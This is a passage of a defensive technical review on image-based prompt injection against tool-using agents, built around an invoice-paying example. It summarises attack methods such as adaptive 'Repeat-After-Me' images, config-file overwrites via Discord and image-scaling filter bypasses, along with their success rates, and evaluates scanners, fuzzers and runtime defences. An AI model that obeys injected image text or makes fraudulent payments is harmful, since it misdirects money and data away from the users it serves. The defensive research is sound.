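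*Agent Audit* (Zhang, Nian and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source tool for Python agents that starts tracing the path after the model. Agent Audit treats a tool's arguments and the model's replies as untrusted, then looks within each function for a route from them to a dangerous operation, such as running code or querying a database. This is a sensible way around the missing summary, and it can catch a tool that passes its argument straight to a system command. However, it doesn't follow data from one function to another. A payment function can also be dangerous without containing any of these operations. If `pay_invoice` correctly sends money to whatever account it receives, Agent Audit would probably not report it.

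The developers tested Agent Audit on 22 samples containing 42 known flaws. It found 40 of them and raised six false alarms, for a recall of 95.24% and a precision of 86.96%. Two general-purpose rule-based analysers raised no false alarms but found far fewer flaws: Semgrep found 10 and Bandit found 11. Bandit's published recall of 29.7% is based on only 37 flaws, and would be 26.2% over all 42. The comparison favours a specialised tool, since 22 of the flaws were exposed credentials or unsafe MCP settings, and Semgrep found only one of those.

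Semgrep was much less precise in another evaluation. *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran several analyzers on 100 publicly available MCP servers and tried to reproduce each reported problem in an isolated environment. It confirmed 27 of Semgrep's 141 reports, a precision of 19.15%, compared with 100% on Agent Audit's samples. Many of the rejected reports concerned dangerous functions that an attacker couldn't reach or that the surrounding code restricted. Precision evidently depends heavily on the test set, so Agent Audit's 87% may not hold on a buyer's own code.

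Zha and colleagues' own analyzer, SCAN-MCP, looks for harm that arises only when an agent uses several tools in sequence. In their example, one tool runs commands but blocks dangerous ones, and another writes files. An attacker can have the second tool write a script containing a blocked command, then have the first tool run the script. Neither tool calls the other, so a conventional analyzer finds no connection. For each ordered pair of tools, SCAN-MCP uses a language model to judge whether the output or side effects of the first could feed the second, then filters the answers with fixed rules.

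The researchers confirmed 124 of SCAN-MCP's 150 reports, including 19 of the 20 that involved several tools. None of those 19 attacks worked when the researchers ran only the last tool. Without its filters, SCAN-MCP found 44 more confirmed problems but also raised hundreds of false alarms. The study assumes an attacker who can request any tool call directly. Someone who controls only an image must first get the model to make the calls, so the confirmed findings show what the tools allow but not whether an image could trigger it.

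Cui's analyzer, AgentSecGraph, located 23,866 sensitive operations in 67 agent projects and could trace an input to 41.15% of them. The figure was 84.14% for operations that write files, 11.28% for calls to external tools, and 1.87% for browser control. Some of the untraced operations may have no connection to an outside input, but the figure was lowest for browser control, which is what an agent working from screenshots mostly does.

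| Tool | How it handles the model call | Are images a named source? | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Audit | Treats tool arguments and model replies as untrusted | No | 87% | 95% of 42 known flaws |
| AgentFlow | Assumes the agent may call any tool it has | No | 73% of 100 reports | Not measured |
| SCAN-MCP | Asks a language model which tools could feed each other | No | 83% of 150 reports | Not measured |
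| AgentSecGraph | Traces inputs through written code | No | Not measured | Not measured |
| agentic-guard | Links every source tool to every sink tool | No | Not measured | Not measured |
| Toxic flow analysis | Maps possible sequences of tools | No | Not measured | Not measured |
| Xygeni's multimodal rule | Does not trace paths | Yes | Not measured | Not measured |

Only the last tool deals with images specifically, and it checks for a missing filter. None of the published precision and recall figures measures how well a tool finds paths from images to tool calls.

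### Checking the configuration

An agent's settings can matter as much as its code. The first setting to check is whether tool calls run without approval, as they did in the Gemini CLI demonstration. Some frameworks set this in code. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a single setting requires approval every time the agent sends an email. Other products store the setting on each user's computer, so inspecting the project's code won't reveal it.

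agentic-guard treats an approval step as enough to break a dangerous path, which is generous. If the confirmation shows an employee the supplier's name and $1,240.00 but leaves out the account number, the employee can't notice that the account is wrong. The inspector should therefore check what the confirmation displays and whether it takes those values from the actual call. A summary written by the model could repeat whatever the image made it believe.

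Scanners can also check permissions. Agent Audit reads nine formats of MCP configuration file and reports problems such as access to the whole file system, servers from unverified sources and missing authentication. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) presents a tool that examines both a server's code and its tool descriptions, because ordinary analyzers don't interpret the descriptions.

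These checks can find permissions that no task needs, but the right permissions also depend on the task. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of an agent that a user asks to comment on one issue in a software project. The agent needs only write access to that comment box, but nobody knows this until the user makes the request. A configuration file can therefore set only the most permissions the agent may ever have. The expense agent needs permission to make payments, even though many requests, such as a question about an invoice's total, don't require a payment.

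Inspectors should read configuration files together with the code. *λ_A* (2026) describes a program that checks agent configuration files for errors. When it read only those files, 54% of its reports were correct, compared with 96% when it also read the accompanying Python code. Much of what seemed to be missing from the configuration files was defined in the code.

The last check is whether the agent's filters cover images. A developer might add a filter that scans messages for injected instructions and later switch to a model that accepts images. If the filter reads only text, images then pass through unexamined. Xygeni's *Multimodal input without sanitization* documents a rule that reports any agent whose model accepts images, audio or video when none of the agent's safeguards covers that type of input.

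The rule is useful but crude. It checks whether the model can accept images, so it could report an agent that never receives one. It is also satisfied once a safeguard is declared to cover images, whether or not the safeguard works. OpenAI describes the same limitation in static analysis generally, where an analyzer can detect that a cleaning function ran but usually can't determine whether it worked.

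Xygeni recommends using a filter that handles images, running text checks on any words extracted from them, re-encoding the files, and removing their metadata. Re-encoding may disturb some computed pixel patterns, but legible text normally survives it. Removing metadata helps only if the harness would otherwise pass it to the model.

If the harness filters an image before shrinking it, an image-scaling attack can get past the filter. An inspector can find this flaw by reading the harness code, unless the provider's service shrinks the image.

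### The invoice agent, path by path

Suppose an inspector finds the following in the expense agent. Employees upload photographs, and the harness also collects attachments from the accounts mailbox. `pay_invoice` rejects any payee who isn't in the supplier records, but sends the money to whatever account number it receives. Payments up to $2,000 need no approval. `send_email` accepts any address. A filter scans the text of requests and emails for injected instructions but ignores images.

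| Source | Sink | Check in the code or settings | Finding | What inspection leaves undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph or attachment | `account` | Must be text | Serious: nothing ties the account to the payee | Whether the model would copy a fraudulent number |
| Photograph or attachment | `payee` | Must be in the supplier records | Partly protected | Whether an image could make the agent pay the wrong genuine supplier |
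| Photograph or attachment | `amount` | Approval above $2,000 | Smaller false amounts go through unseen | Whether the company owes the money |
| Photograph or attachment | The decision to call `pay_invoice` | Approval above $2,000 | An image could cause a small payment | Whether a forged approval stamp would persuade the model |
| Photograph or attachment | `to` and `body` in `send_email` | None | Serious: company data could go to a stranger | Whether the model would obey, and what data it has at that moment |
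| Attachment from the mailbox | The model's input | Filter on the email's text only | Strangers' images reach the model unfiltered | Whether an image filter would stop a real attack |

A text search for paths written in the code or configuration would probably find none of these rows, because every path runs through the model. A search that assumes the model can pass anything to any tool finds all of them, and the list is still short enough to review in an afternoon.

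If the developer removes the `account` argument and has `pay_invoice` look up the account number in the supplier records, an inspector can confirm by reading the function that no number in an image reaches the bank through this tool. This holds for any model and any image, because it depends only on the code. It would fail if the agent also had a tool for editing supplier records, since an image could then cause the agent to change the record before making the payment. The inspector therefore has to repeat this check whenever someone adds a tool.

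Most entries in the last column depend on how the model behaves, so the next step is to run the agent. *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?* (2026) uses static analysis this way for text attacks hidden in skills, which are packaged instructions that an agent loads. Its search of 11 agents found 1,566 call paths leading to sensitive operations. The researchers used each path as a target for a test on the running agent, rather than counting it as a vulnerability.

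## Testing whether an image can control a tool call

A tester can check whether the expense agent would copy a fraudulent account number from a photograph by giving the running agent hostile images and recording its tool calls. The results depend heavily on the test method. In one study, two attacks on the same open-weight model scored 0% and 100%.

### What a meaningful test needs

Chen and colleagues consider a test realistic only if the user makes a specific, legitimate request, the attacker changes only the image and chooses the harmful outcome in advance, and the attack works without access to the model's weights. Each earlier attack they reviewed either relaxed one of these conditions or worked poorly on the newer models they tested.

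For the expense agent, the benign prompt should be something an employee would type, such as a request to pay the attached invoice. *VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) found that the choice of request can greatly change the result. It tested an agent running Gemini 2.5 Pro on malicious emails. The agent attempted the attacker's task in 96.67% of cases when the user had asked it to reply to emails, but in only 16.67% when the user had asked for a summary. Replying already involves sending messages, so sending one more probably seemed to fit the task. An agent that regularly pays invoices may be similarly open to an injected payment, and a tester who only asks it for invoice totals could miss this.

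An attack should count as successful only if the agent requests the exact tool and arguments the attacker specified. Ordinary software can check this, for example by looking for the tester's chosen account number in the `account` argument of a `pay_invoice` call. Text saying that the model intends to pay, or printed code that would do so, should not count because neither makes a payment.

Failed attempts are worth recording. Cao and colleagues count attempted and completed attacks separately, and they found that one agent, UI-TARS, was susceptible to the injections but not capable enough to finish the malicious tasks. A developer who saw only the attacks' success rate might think the agent secure, then switch to a more capable model and find that the attacks work.

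The tester should also run every task with a clean image, because agents make wrong calls even without an attacker. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a 6.8% rate of unauthorized transactions when the model ran without its usual confirmation policy in workplace tests full of ambiguous instructions and similar-looking resources. A wrong payment is evidence of a successful injection only if the agent doesn't make the same payment when given the clean invoice.

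Finally, the simulated attacker must be able to revise an attack that fails, as a real one would.

### Repeat-After-Me

Chen and colleagues designed their test, Repeat-After-Me, to meet these requirements. It has three scenarios of 100 tasks each. In the main tool-call scenario, the model receives a scanned document, a question about it, and a tool that the question doesn't require. The developer's instructions permit a call only if the user's request explicitly needs one. The tools come from two existing text benchmarks and include one that pays a bill and one that lets a guest in through a smart lock.

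Earlier attacks usually described the attacker's task in the image and relied on the model to carry it out instead of the user's. Repeat-After-Me shows the model the output the attacker wants, so the model only has to repeat it and can still answer the user's question afterwards. If this fails, another language model analyzes the response and proposes a revision. The search uses up to 1,600 queries per task.

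| Model | Goal described in plain language | Repeat-After-Me, before the search | Repeat-After-Me, after the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 4% | 47% |
| GPT-5.5 | 9% | 6% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18% | 32% | 85% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 24% | 78% | 96% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0% | 41% | 100% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 1% | 29% | 85% |

The table gives the share of tasks in which the model made the exact tool call. The last three models have open weights. The search raised the success rate most on the models that had looked safest. A tester who tried only the initial version of Repeat-After-Me on Claude Opus 4.7 would have reported a success rate of 4%. The median successful search took 17 rounds of revision on Opus 4.7 and one on Gemini 3.1 Pro, so a test that allowed few rounds would exaggerate the difference between these models.

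The 47% is the share of tasks for which the search eventually found a working image, not the chance that a single hostile invoice will work. It is probably the more useful figure for someone securing an agent, because an attacker can discard the failures and send only the image that worked.

In another scenario, the system prompt contained private details about a made-up user and told the model not to reveal them. The attack extracted the chosen detail in 90% of tasks on Opus 4.7, 99% on GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 82% to 100% on the open-weight models. Extracting a detail is easier than causing a tool call, because the attacker needs only the start of a sentence that the model will complete. It is also less directly harmful, because the attacker gets the detail only if they can read the reply.

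The injected text was visible to anyone who looked at the page. At the faintest contrast the researchers tried, the success rate on tool calls fell to 0% on Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, but was still 77% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. An employee who glances at each invoice might therefore catch the attacks that work on Opus and GPT-5.5 but miss some of those that work on Gemini.

#### When the attacker can't practise on the target

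A supplier who sends a hostile invoice may not know which model the company uses or what the employee will type. Chen and colleagues tested each of these limitations.

To test attacks on an unknown model, the researchers developed injections against Opus 4.7 and tried them on the other two commercial models. These injections produced the exact tool call in 20% of tasks on GPT-5.5 and 39% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The paper says that 46% of the injections that worked on Opus 4.7 also worked on Gemini, but its results indicate that the 46% is the 39% transfer rate divided by the 85% success rate of attacks made for Gemini.

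The test for an unknown request used the same model but put each injection on a different document with a different question. The success rate was 30% on GPT-5.5 and 56% on Gemini 3.1 Pro, about two-thirds of the original rates. An attacker who can pay for access to the same model could therefore practise on invented invoices and still achieve much of the original success rate. Hiding the expense agent's system prompt would not prevent this, because the attack doesn't rely on knowing it.

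In these tests, the image was always in the user's message, never in a tool result. Chen and colleagues expect the attack to work less well in tool results because models are trained to give them less authority than users, which is plausible but unproven. For the expense agent, the evidence would therefore cover an image the employee uploads but not an attachment that a mail tool fetches. A stranger could more easily supply the mail attachment, so a tester should try both.

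#### Text and image together

The remaining scenario simulates OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a Discord channel. A stranger tries to make the agent overwrite one of its configuration files. The agent loads these files into its system prompt every time it starts, so a sentence the stranger adds would have the same authority as the developer's instructions. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the agent made the exact tool call and posted nothing else that might alert someone in the channel.

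| Model | Text alone | Text and image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32% | 100% |

The text-only attack was also adaptive and ran for up to 1,600 steps. The researchers then attacked a real OpenClaw agent running Gemini 3.1 Pro. The agent overwrote its configuration file, then downloaded and ran a malicious script.

GPT-5.5 resisted every text attack in this scenario but failed nine times in ten when the attacker could add a picture, so the comparison is important for anyone who has tested an agent only with text. The figures don't measure what an image can do by itself, because every image came with a message from the stranger that was also an injection. The agent also had no competing task from a trusted user.

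### Why older attacks scored near zero

Chen and colleagues also ran four other attacks on the tool-call tasks. Two of them, ARE and CoTTA, use publicly available models to compute pixel changes that might also work on an unknown model. ARE never produced the right tool call, and CoTTA produced it only on Gemini 3.1 Pro, in 10% of tasks. Both methods are limited to small images of a fixed size, which might have explained the poor results. So the researchers built a stronger version that used three open-weight vision-language models, accepted larger images and put no limit on how much the pixels could change. It scored 0% on all six models.

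They suggest that the cause is the number of possible outputs. An image classifier with *K* labels has *K* possible answers, and an attacker often needs only to push the image across the boundary between two of them. A language model with a vocabulary of *N* tokens has *N*ᴸ possible outputs of length *L*. For a vocabulary of 100,000 and a tool call of 30 tokens, that is 10¹⁵⁰ outputs, very few of which are the call the attacker wants. Models also differ in how they divide text into tokens and format a conversation, so an image computed on one model may not produce the exact call on another. An attacker with the weights of the target model doesn't face this problem, as Fu and colleagues' results on LLaMA Adapter showed.

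In the fourth attack, which follows VPI-Bench, the image contains the attacker's goal in ordinary language. This attack averaged 8.7% across the six models. The models may treat such a sentence as part of the document they are reading, which would fit the preference for typed instructions over those in images.

VPI-Bench's own results are far higher. Its 306 test cases use imitations of Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, a messaging service and an email client, with the attacker's instructions placed in pop-ups, messages or emails. Cao and colleagues tested two kinds of agent. Computer-use agents work from screenshots and can control the whole machine, including its files. In this role, Claude Sonnet 3.7 completed between 16.7% and 46.2% of the malicious tasks, depending on the site, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 completed between 0% and 51.3%. Browser agents, which can act only on web pages, completed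 between 16.7% and 100% across six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The browser results are weak evidence about images, because the injected text was also in the page's HTML, which those agents read. DeepSeek-V3, one of the six models, takes only text as input and still completed 75% to 83% of the malicious tasks on the three sites with pop-ups, so the text in the HTML was evidently enough. The computer-use results are better evidence of what an injection in a screenshot can do, but they cover two Claude models from 2024 and early 2025.

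The two studies also count success differently. In VPI-Bench, three language models read each trace and vote on whether the agent completed the malicious task. Their majority verdict matched human labels 95% of the time. Voting is reasonable for a task with many steps that has no single correct call, such as finding a bank file and uploading it, but it is less strict than comparing every argument with the attacker's choice. Chen and colleagues' low score for the plain-language attack is therefore not a failed replication of VPI-Bench, since the models, the tasks and the definition of success all changed.

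Claude Sonnet 3.7 completed every malicious task on the imitation Amazon site as a browser agent and 31.7% of them as a computer-use agent. Cao and colleagues attribute the lower vulnerability of computer-use agents partly to extra defences in Anthropic's framework. But the two kinds of agent also received different test cases and inputs, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the defences.

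### What the model developers report

All of Repeat-After-Me's target models have successors, and a buyer will want figures for the current models. Developers publish safety reports, called system cards, with new models. These cards include results on prompt injection, but the results are hard to apply to images.

Gray Swan, a company that specialises in attacking AI systems, tested GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI on 1,810 selected attacks in coding, tool use and computer use. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5%, averaged over the harmful behaviours tested, compared with 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's own automated tests of indirect injection, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks, up from 96.23%. The model's system card gives no separate figure for injections in images, and its section on image inputs tests only whether the model refuses forbidden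 requests from a user.

The difference between the 8.5% and GPT-5.5's 47% does not show that the danger from images has fallen by four-fifths. Gray Swan's attacks came from competitions held before GPT-6 Astra's release, so nobody had revised them for that model, and the limit was 15 attempts instead of 1,600. The improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol is probably real, since both models faced the same attacks, but how much of it extends to images is unknown.

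Claude Mythos 5 had the best result up to that time on a Gray Swan benchmark for prompt injection, according to Anthropic's system card, which treats the finding as applying to Claude Fable 5 as well. A commentary on the next release, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, says robustness to indirect injection improved again. These results are useful for comparing models, but a buyer can't tell from a ranking how often a hostile invoice would get through.

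Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a testing programme that continuously runs adaptive attacks against past, current and future versions of Gemini. For a company's own testing, this approach is better than a single assessment before launch, because earlier results may not hold for a new model version. Gavish (2026), of Google's security staff, writes in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that indirect prompt injection isn't a problem one solves and moves on from.

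### Searching for exploitable paths automatically

In the tests so far, the researchers chose the tool call in advance. For an agent with many tools, a tester also needs to find which calls are worth attacking. Fuzzing is an established software security technique in which testers feed a program many varied inputs and watch for failures. Researchers have adapted it to agents in two tools.

*Make Agent Defeat Agent* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents AgentFuzz, which first uses static analysis to find dangerous operations and the functions that lead to them. A language model then reads the names of those functions and writes a request that should make the agent use them. AgentFuzz runs the request, measures how close the agent came to the dangerous operation, and revises either the task or the value in the request. Once the agent reaches the operation, AgentFuzz inserts a harmless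 marker and checks whether it arrives there. Each report therefore includes a working demonstration, which static analysis alone can't provide.

In 20 open-source agents with 828 dangerous operations, AgentFuzz found 34 previously unknown vulnerabilities, all of which the researchers confirmed were exploitable. LLMSmith, a static analyzer, found 10 and raised 332 false alarms. AgentFuzz's published recall of 97% is less certain because it covers only the 35 flaws that one of the two tools had found. The researchers also inspected 83 operations that AgentFuzz had passed as safe and found one real flaw. If that proportion held for all the operations it passed, AgentFuzz would have missed about ten flaws, and its recall would be closer to 80%. That estimate rests on a single case, but it suggests that testing should continue even when AgentFuzz finds no flaws.

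In the flaw it missed, the agent stored the attacker's text during one interaction and used it dangerously in the next. *ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) looks for flaws of this kind, which span several tool calls. SCAN-MCP has a similar aim, but ChainFuzzer makes a running agent carry out the whole sequence.

ChainFuzzer starts with dangerous tools and works backwards to find others that could supply their arguments. It then writes a request meant to lead the agent through the whole chain of tools. Because agents are unpredictable, it compares the trace with the intended sequence and repairs the request where the agent deviated. On a sample of 200 chains, the initial requests led the agent through the intended sequence in 27% of runs, and the repaired requests did so in 95%. Across 20 agents with 998 tools, ChainFuzzer confirmed 365 vulnerabilities. Testing each tool separately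 would have missed the 302 that needed more than one tool.

Neither study tested images. AgentFuzz assumes a malicious user who types requests to the agent. ChainFuzzer delivered its attacks through the user's request in 225 cases and through outside content, such as web pages and files, in the other 140. Those 140 are closer to a hostile invoice, and they show that outside content can trigger a dangerous chain of tool calls. But the researchers wrote the user's request so that the agent would follow that chain. It remains to be tested whether an agent would do so when given an employee's ordinary request and a stranger's image.

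Like Agent Audit, both tools look for traditional flaws, such as database injection and running unauthorized code, so they also miss a payment to the wrong account. The test writer has to specify that a payment to an unknown account is a failure.

### How much a success rate can establish

Repeat-After-Me used 100 tasks per scenario, and another 100 tasks of the same type would give a somewhat different result. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. For a success rate *p* observed in *n* tests, the 95% Wilson interval, which behaves well for small samples and extreme rates, is

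( *p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ) / ( 1 + *z*²/*n* )

with *z* = 1.96. For 47 successes in 100 tests, this gives about 37.5% to 56.7%. For Gemini 3.1 Pro's 85 successes, it gives 76.7% to 90.7%. The intervals don't overlap, so Gemini was very likely more vulnerable to this attack than Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. By contrast, GPT-5.5's scores of 9% and 6% before the search are too close to show which attack was better.

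Even when no attack succeeds, the upper limit is above zero. It simplifies to *z*²/(*n* + *z*²), which is about 3.7% for 100 tests, so a company that processes 10,000 hostile invoices could still see up to 370 successful attacks. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,840 attempts without a success.

Repeating the same tests doesn't solve this problem. Cao and colleagues ran each case three times and report how much the results varied. For GPT-4o on the messaging site, the success rate was 60% every time. But the published percentages imply only ten cases of this type, and six successes in ten give an interval from 31% to 83%. The repetitions show that the agent behaved consistently on those ten cases, but not how it would behave on others.

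All these intervals assume that future attacks resemble the tested ones, as if someone had drawn both at random from the same collection. An adaptive attacker doesn't draw from that collection. Such an attacker tries many variations, keeps the best, and aims at whichever tool and request are weakest. Even a very low failure rate may not be enough against this. If every attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, which is the average rate in OpenAI's internal tests of GPT-6 Astra, the chance of at least one success in 1,600 attempts would be

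1 − 0.9979¹⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 97%

Real attempts aren't independent, so this is only an illustration. All 1,600 attempts might fail on some tasks, while an attacker who learns from each failure might need far fewer on others.

With Claude Opus 4.7, Repeat-After-Me succeeded on 4 of 100 tasks before the search (an interval of 1.6% to 9.8%). The adaptive attack succeeded on 47 of the same 100 tasks.

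## Detecting an injection while the agent runs

Since no model resists every attack, developers add checks that run while the agent works. A check can examine the image before the model receives it, the model's internal signals while it processes the image, or the tool call before the harness runs it. Customers of a commercial service can't use some of these checks because they lack the necessary access to the model.

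Most of the checks look for an injected instruction, but a fraudulent invoice may not contain one. Suppose a criminal intercepts a genuine invoice and replaces the supplier's account number, and the employee then asks the expense agent to pay it. This invoice is a useful test case because the false account number is the only thing wrong with it.

### Screening the image and warning the model

Chen and colleagues tried seven simple defences on the images their Repeat-After-Me attack produced. The table shows how often the model still made the attacker's exact tool call.

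| Defence | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 47% | 85% |
| Recognized text added, with suspected injections removed | 38% | 19% | 46% |
| The same, plus a warning about instructions found only in the image | 32% | 3% | 16% |
| All recognized text added, marked as untrusted | 21% | 6% | 5% |
| Heavy JPEG compression | 21% | 24% | 65% |
| Resolution halved, then restored | 4% | 25% | 57% |
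| Warning to treat text in images as data | 36% | 11% | 14% |
| Warning to call only tools the user asked for | 46% | 8% | 18% |

No defence brought the rate close to zero on all three models. The defences may also work less well than measured, because the researchers developed the images against undefended models and did not revise them after adding the defences.

#### Reading the text separately

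In the three defences that use recognized text, a second model, GPT-5-mini, extracted the text from the image. The main model received this text with the original image and the user's question. Removing suspected injections from the extracted text was less effective than leaving them in and marking all the text as untrusted, probably because the filter cleaned only the extracted copy and the main model could still read the injection in the image. The marks may have made the model more cautious about the same words in the image, but the experiment did not test the marks and the filter separately.

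A developer could pass only the filtered text to the main model. The filter would then matter more, but any injection it missed would arrive as typed text, which models follow more readily than text in an image. The main model would also lose the layout of the page, which may be the only thing that connects a number to its label.

The recognizer would correctly read the new account number on the altered invoice. A filter that looks for instructions would not remove the number, because it is not an instruction.

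#### Re-encoding and resizing

Halving an image's resolution and then restoring it blurs small letters. This nearly stopped the attack on GPT-5.5, but the attack still worked on Gemini 3.1 Pro in 57% of tasks. Small type also weakened the attack much less on Gemini. When Chen and colleagues set the injected text 8 pixels high, the attack succeeded in 5% of tasks on GPT-5.5, 7% on Opus 4.7 and 76% on Gemini. A developer who tunes the blur on one model and later switches to another could therefore lose most of the protection.

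Re-encoding is more effective against computed pixel changes, which depend on fine detail. In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026) attacked an image-editing agent built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whose weights they had. Their altered images redirected the agent's plan in 94.22% of cases. JPEG compression cut this to 3.56%, and reducing the number of colours cut it to 2.89%. Even when they designed the changes to survive compression, JPEG held the rate to 8.00%.

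Neither method helps with the altered invoice. The agent has to read the invoice to pay it, and any processing that leaves the genuine digits legible also leaves the false ones legible. A stronger blur might make the model misread a digit, which could send a legitimate payment to the wrong account.

#### Warnings

Warnings are easy to add, but their effect varies greatly between models. A warning to call only the tools the user asked for cut the attack's success rate from 85% to 18% on Gemini but made almost no difference on GPT-5.5. The warning included an example of the attack's wording, which should have made the injection easier to recognize.

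A warning can also make an injection more likely to succeed. *ARGUS* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested two warnings on Qwen2-VL-7B, a small open-weight model. A general warning about prompt injection reduced the success rate of printed instructions from 25.1% to 10.7%, but telling the model to ignore all instructions in the image raised it to 31.5%. The researchers suspect that such warnings direct the model's attention to the injected text.

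A model that treats everything in the image as data would still make the fraudulent payment on the altered invoice, because the account number is data.

### When an instruction in an image is legitimate

An agent should not ignore every instruction in an image, because signs and warnings often carry instructions that the user would want it to follow. In one demonstration by Chang and colleagues, a user asks a robot arm to put a toy rabbit in a box, and a handwritten note nearby warns that the paint is still wet. In another, a user tells a driving agent to go straight ahead, and a roadside advertisement says to turn right. The robot should obey the note and the car should ignore the advertisement, but the model receives both as words in a picture. Invoices present the same problem, since a "PAID" stamp or a colleague's note that the delivery is in dispute is a good reason not to pay.

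The study calls this difficulty trust boundary confusion and distinguishes two errors. An agent fails open when it follows a misleading sign, and fails closed when it ignores a legitimate one. Unlike in most engineering, failing closed is not the safe outcome here, because the agent carries on with the user's request despite the warning.

The researchers tested seven models as agents that edited images or planned actions for a household robot. Each image contained a printed sign that was either helpful, such as a copyright notice, or misleading, such as a request for a different edit. They counted an agent as following the sign if its plan was closer to the sign's instruction than to the user's, which is a looser standard than requiring an exact tool call.

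| Model | Misleading signs followed | Helpful signs followed | Misleading, with the defence | Helpful, with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 97.0% |
| GPT-4o | 8.0% | 65.0% | 0.7% | 99.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.5% | 45.3% | 0.7% | 100.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.5% | 9.3% | 3.3% | 98.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.5% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 90.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 3.0% | 5.0% | 2.3% | 91.0% |
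| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 0.0% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 38.0% |

Without a defence, GPT-5 followed no misleading signs but also ignored more than 96% of the helpful ones. It would still get a perfect score in a test that counted only attacks. A filter that removed every instruction from the image had the same weakness, and on GPT-4o it blocked all the signs, both misleading and helpful.

The defence in the table uses three model calls. The first lists all the text and symbols in the image. The second judges whether they are helpful or misleading by comparing them with the user's request and a set of rules for the setting. The third plans the action, following the text and symbols if they are helpful and the user's request if they are misleading. The results are impressive, but the tests used only a few types of helpful sign, and the researchers wrote the rules for each setting. An agent would probably do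 worse with unfamiliar signs.

The defence was also much weaker against computed pixel changes. On the Qwen agent, it reduced the attack's success rate only from 94.22% to 56.22%, far less than JPEG compression did. The first call probably had little to report, since these images contain no readable instruction.

The altered invoice contains nothing for the judging step to flag. If the criminal added a notice that the supplier had changed banks, the step would have only the image and the employee's request to judge whether the notice was true, and an honest supplier that had changed banks would print the same notice. The expense agent would be safer if writing on an invoice could stop a payment but never redirect one.

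### Examining the model's internal signals

#### ARGUS

As a model processes its input, each layer computes vectors called activations. Lu and colleagues found that they could tell from a model's activations whether it was following the user's instruction or an injected one. They gave Qwen2-VL-7B images with injected instructions, followed by either the correct answer to the user's question or the answer the attacker wanted. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on the activations. In most layers, it distinguished the two cases with nearly 100% accuracy.

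For an activation *a*, the probe computes the score *w*·*a* + *b*, where *w* and *b* are values learned in training. A positive score means that the model is following the injected instruction. ARGUS uses this score to correct the model as well as to detect the attack. In simplified form, it replaces *a* with

*a*′ = *a* − *αw*, where *α* = max(0, (*w*·*a* + *b* + *τ*) / ‖*w*‖²)

The margin *τ* sets how far onto the user's side the activation should end up. For example, if the score is 3, *τ* is 2 and ‖*w*‖² is 1, then *α* is 5 and the new score is −2. If the score is already −2 or lower, *α* is 0 and the activation stays the same. Changing the activation more than necessary made the model worse at the user's task, so the researchers also searched for a direction of change that preserved correct answers.

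ARGUS has three stages, all within the model's normal computation. A probe in the early layers checks the input for an injection, and ARGUS leaves clean inputs unchanged. If the probe detects an injection, ARGUS adjusts the middle layers as the model writes each token. A second probe, in the late layers, then checks the finished response, and ARGUS replaces it with a refusal if the model still followed the injection.

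With images, ARGUS reduced the attack's success rate from 25.1% to 0.1% and added about 3 milliseconds. Accuracy on the user's questions under attack rose from 30.9% to 46.3%, close to the model's 49.6% on clean images. Without the final check, 4.3% of attacks succeeded. ARGUS also reduced the success rate to 0.1% for video and to zero for speech, which was tested on a different model.

These results come from tests on 7-billion-parameter models, using plainly printed or spoken instructions to output a random string. None of the attacks was designed to cause a tool call. ARGUS has to read and change a model's activations, so a company can use it only on a model it runs itself. A customer of a commercial service would depend on the provider to install it.

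On the altered invoice, the probe would probably classify the model as following the user. That would be correct, because the employee asked the agent to pay the invoice and the agent is paying the account printed on it.

#### FlowGuard

FlowGuard needs less access. Yeon, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition*, designed it to compare the model's predictions for the first token of its response under three conditions. The model receives the user's text alone, the image with a neutral request to describe it, and the text and image together. Each condition produces a probability for every possible first token. From these distributions, *P*_text, *P*_image and *P*_both, FlowGuard calculates four numbers:

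*U*_image = KL(*P*_both ‖ *P*_text)

*U*_text = KL(*P*_both ‖ *P*_image)

*R* = 1 − JSD(*P*_text ‖ *P*_image)

*S* = ½(*H*(*P*_text) + *H*(*P*_image)) − *H*(*P*_both)

KL measures how badly one distribution predicts another, so a large *U*_image means adding the image changed the prediction a lot. JSD measures disagreement, so *R* is high when the text and the image lead to similar responses. *H* is entropy, which measures uncertainty, so *S* is positive when combining the inputs makes the model more certain. For example, if the entropy is 2 bits for each input alone and 0.5 bits for both together, *S* is 1.5. If the inputs conflict and the entropy for both together rises to 2.5 bits, *S* is −0.5.

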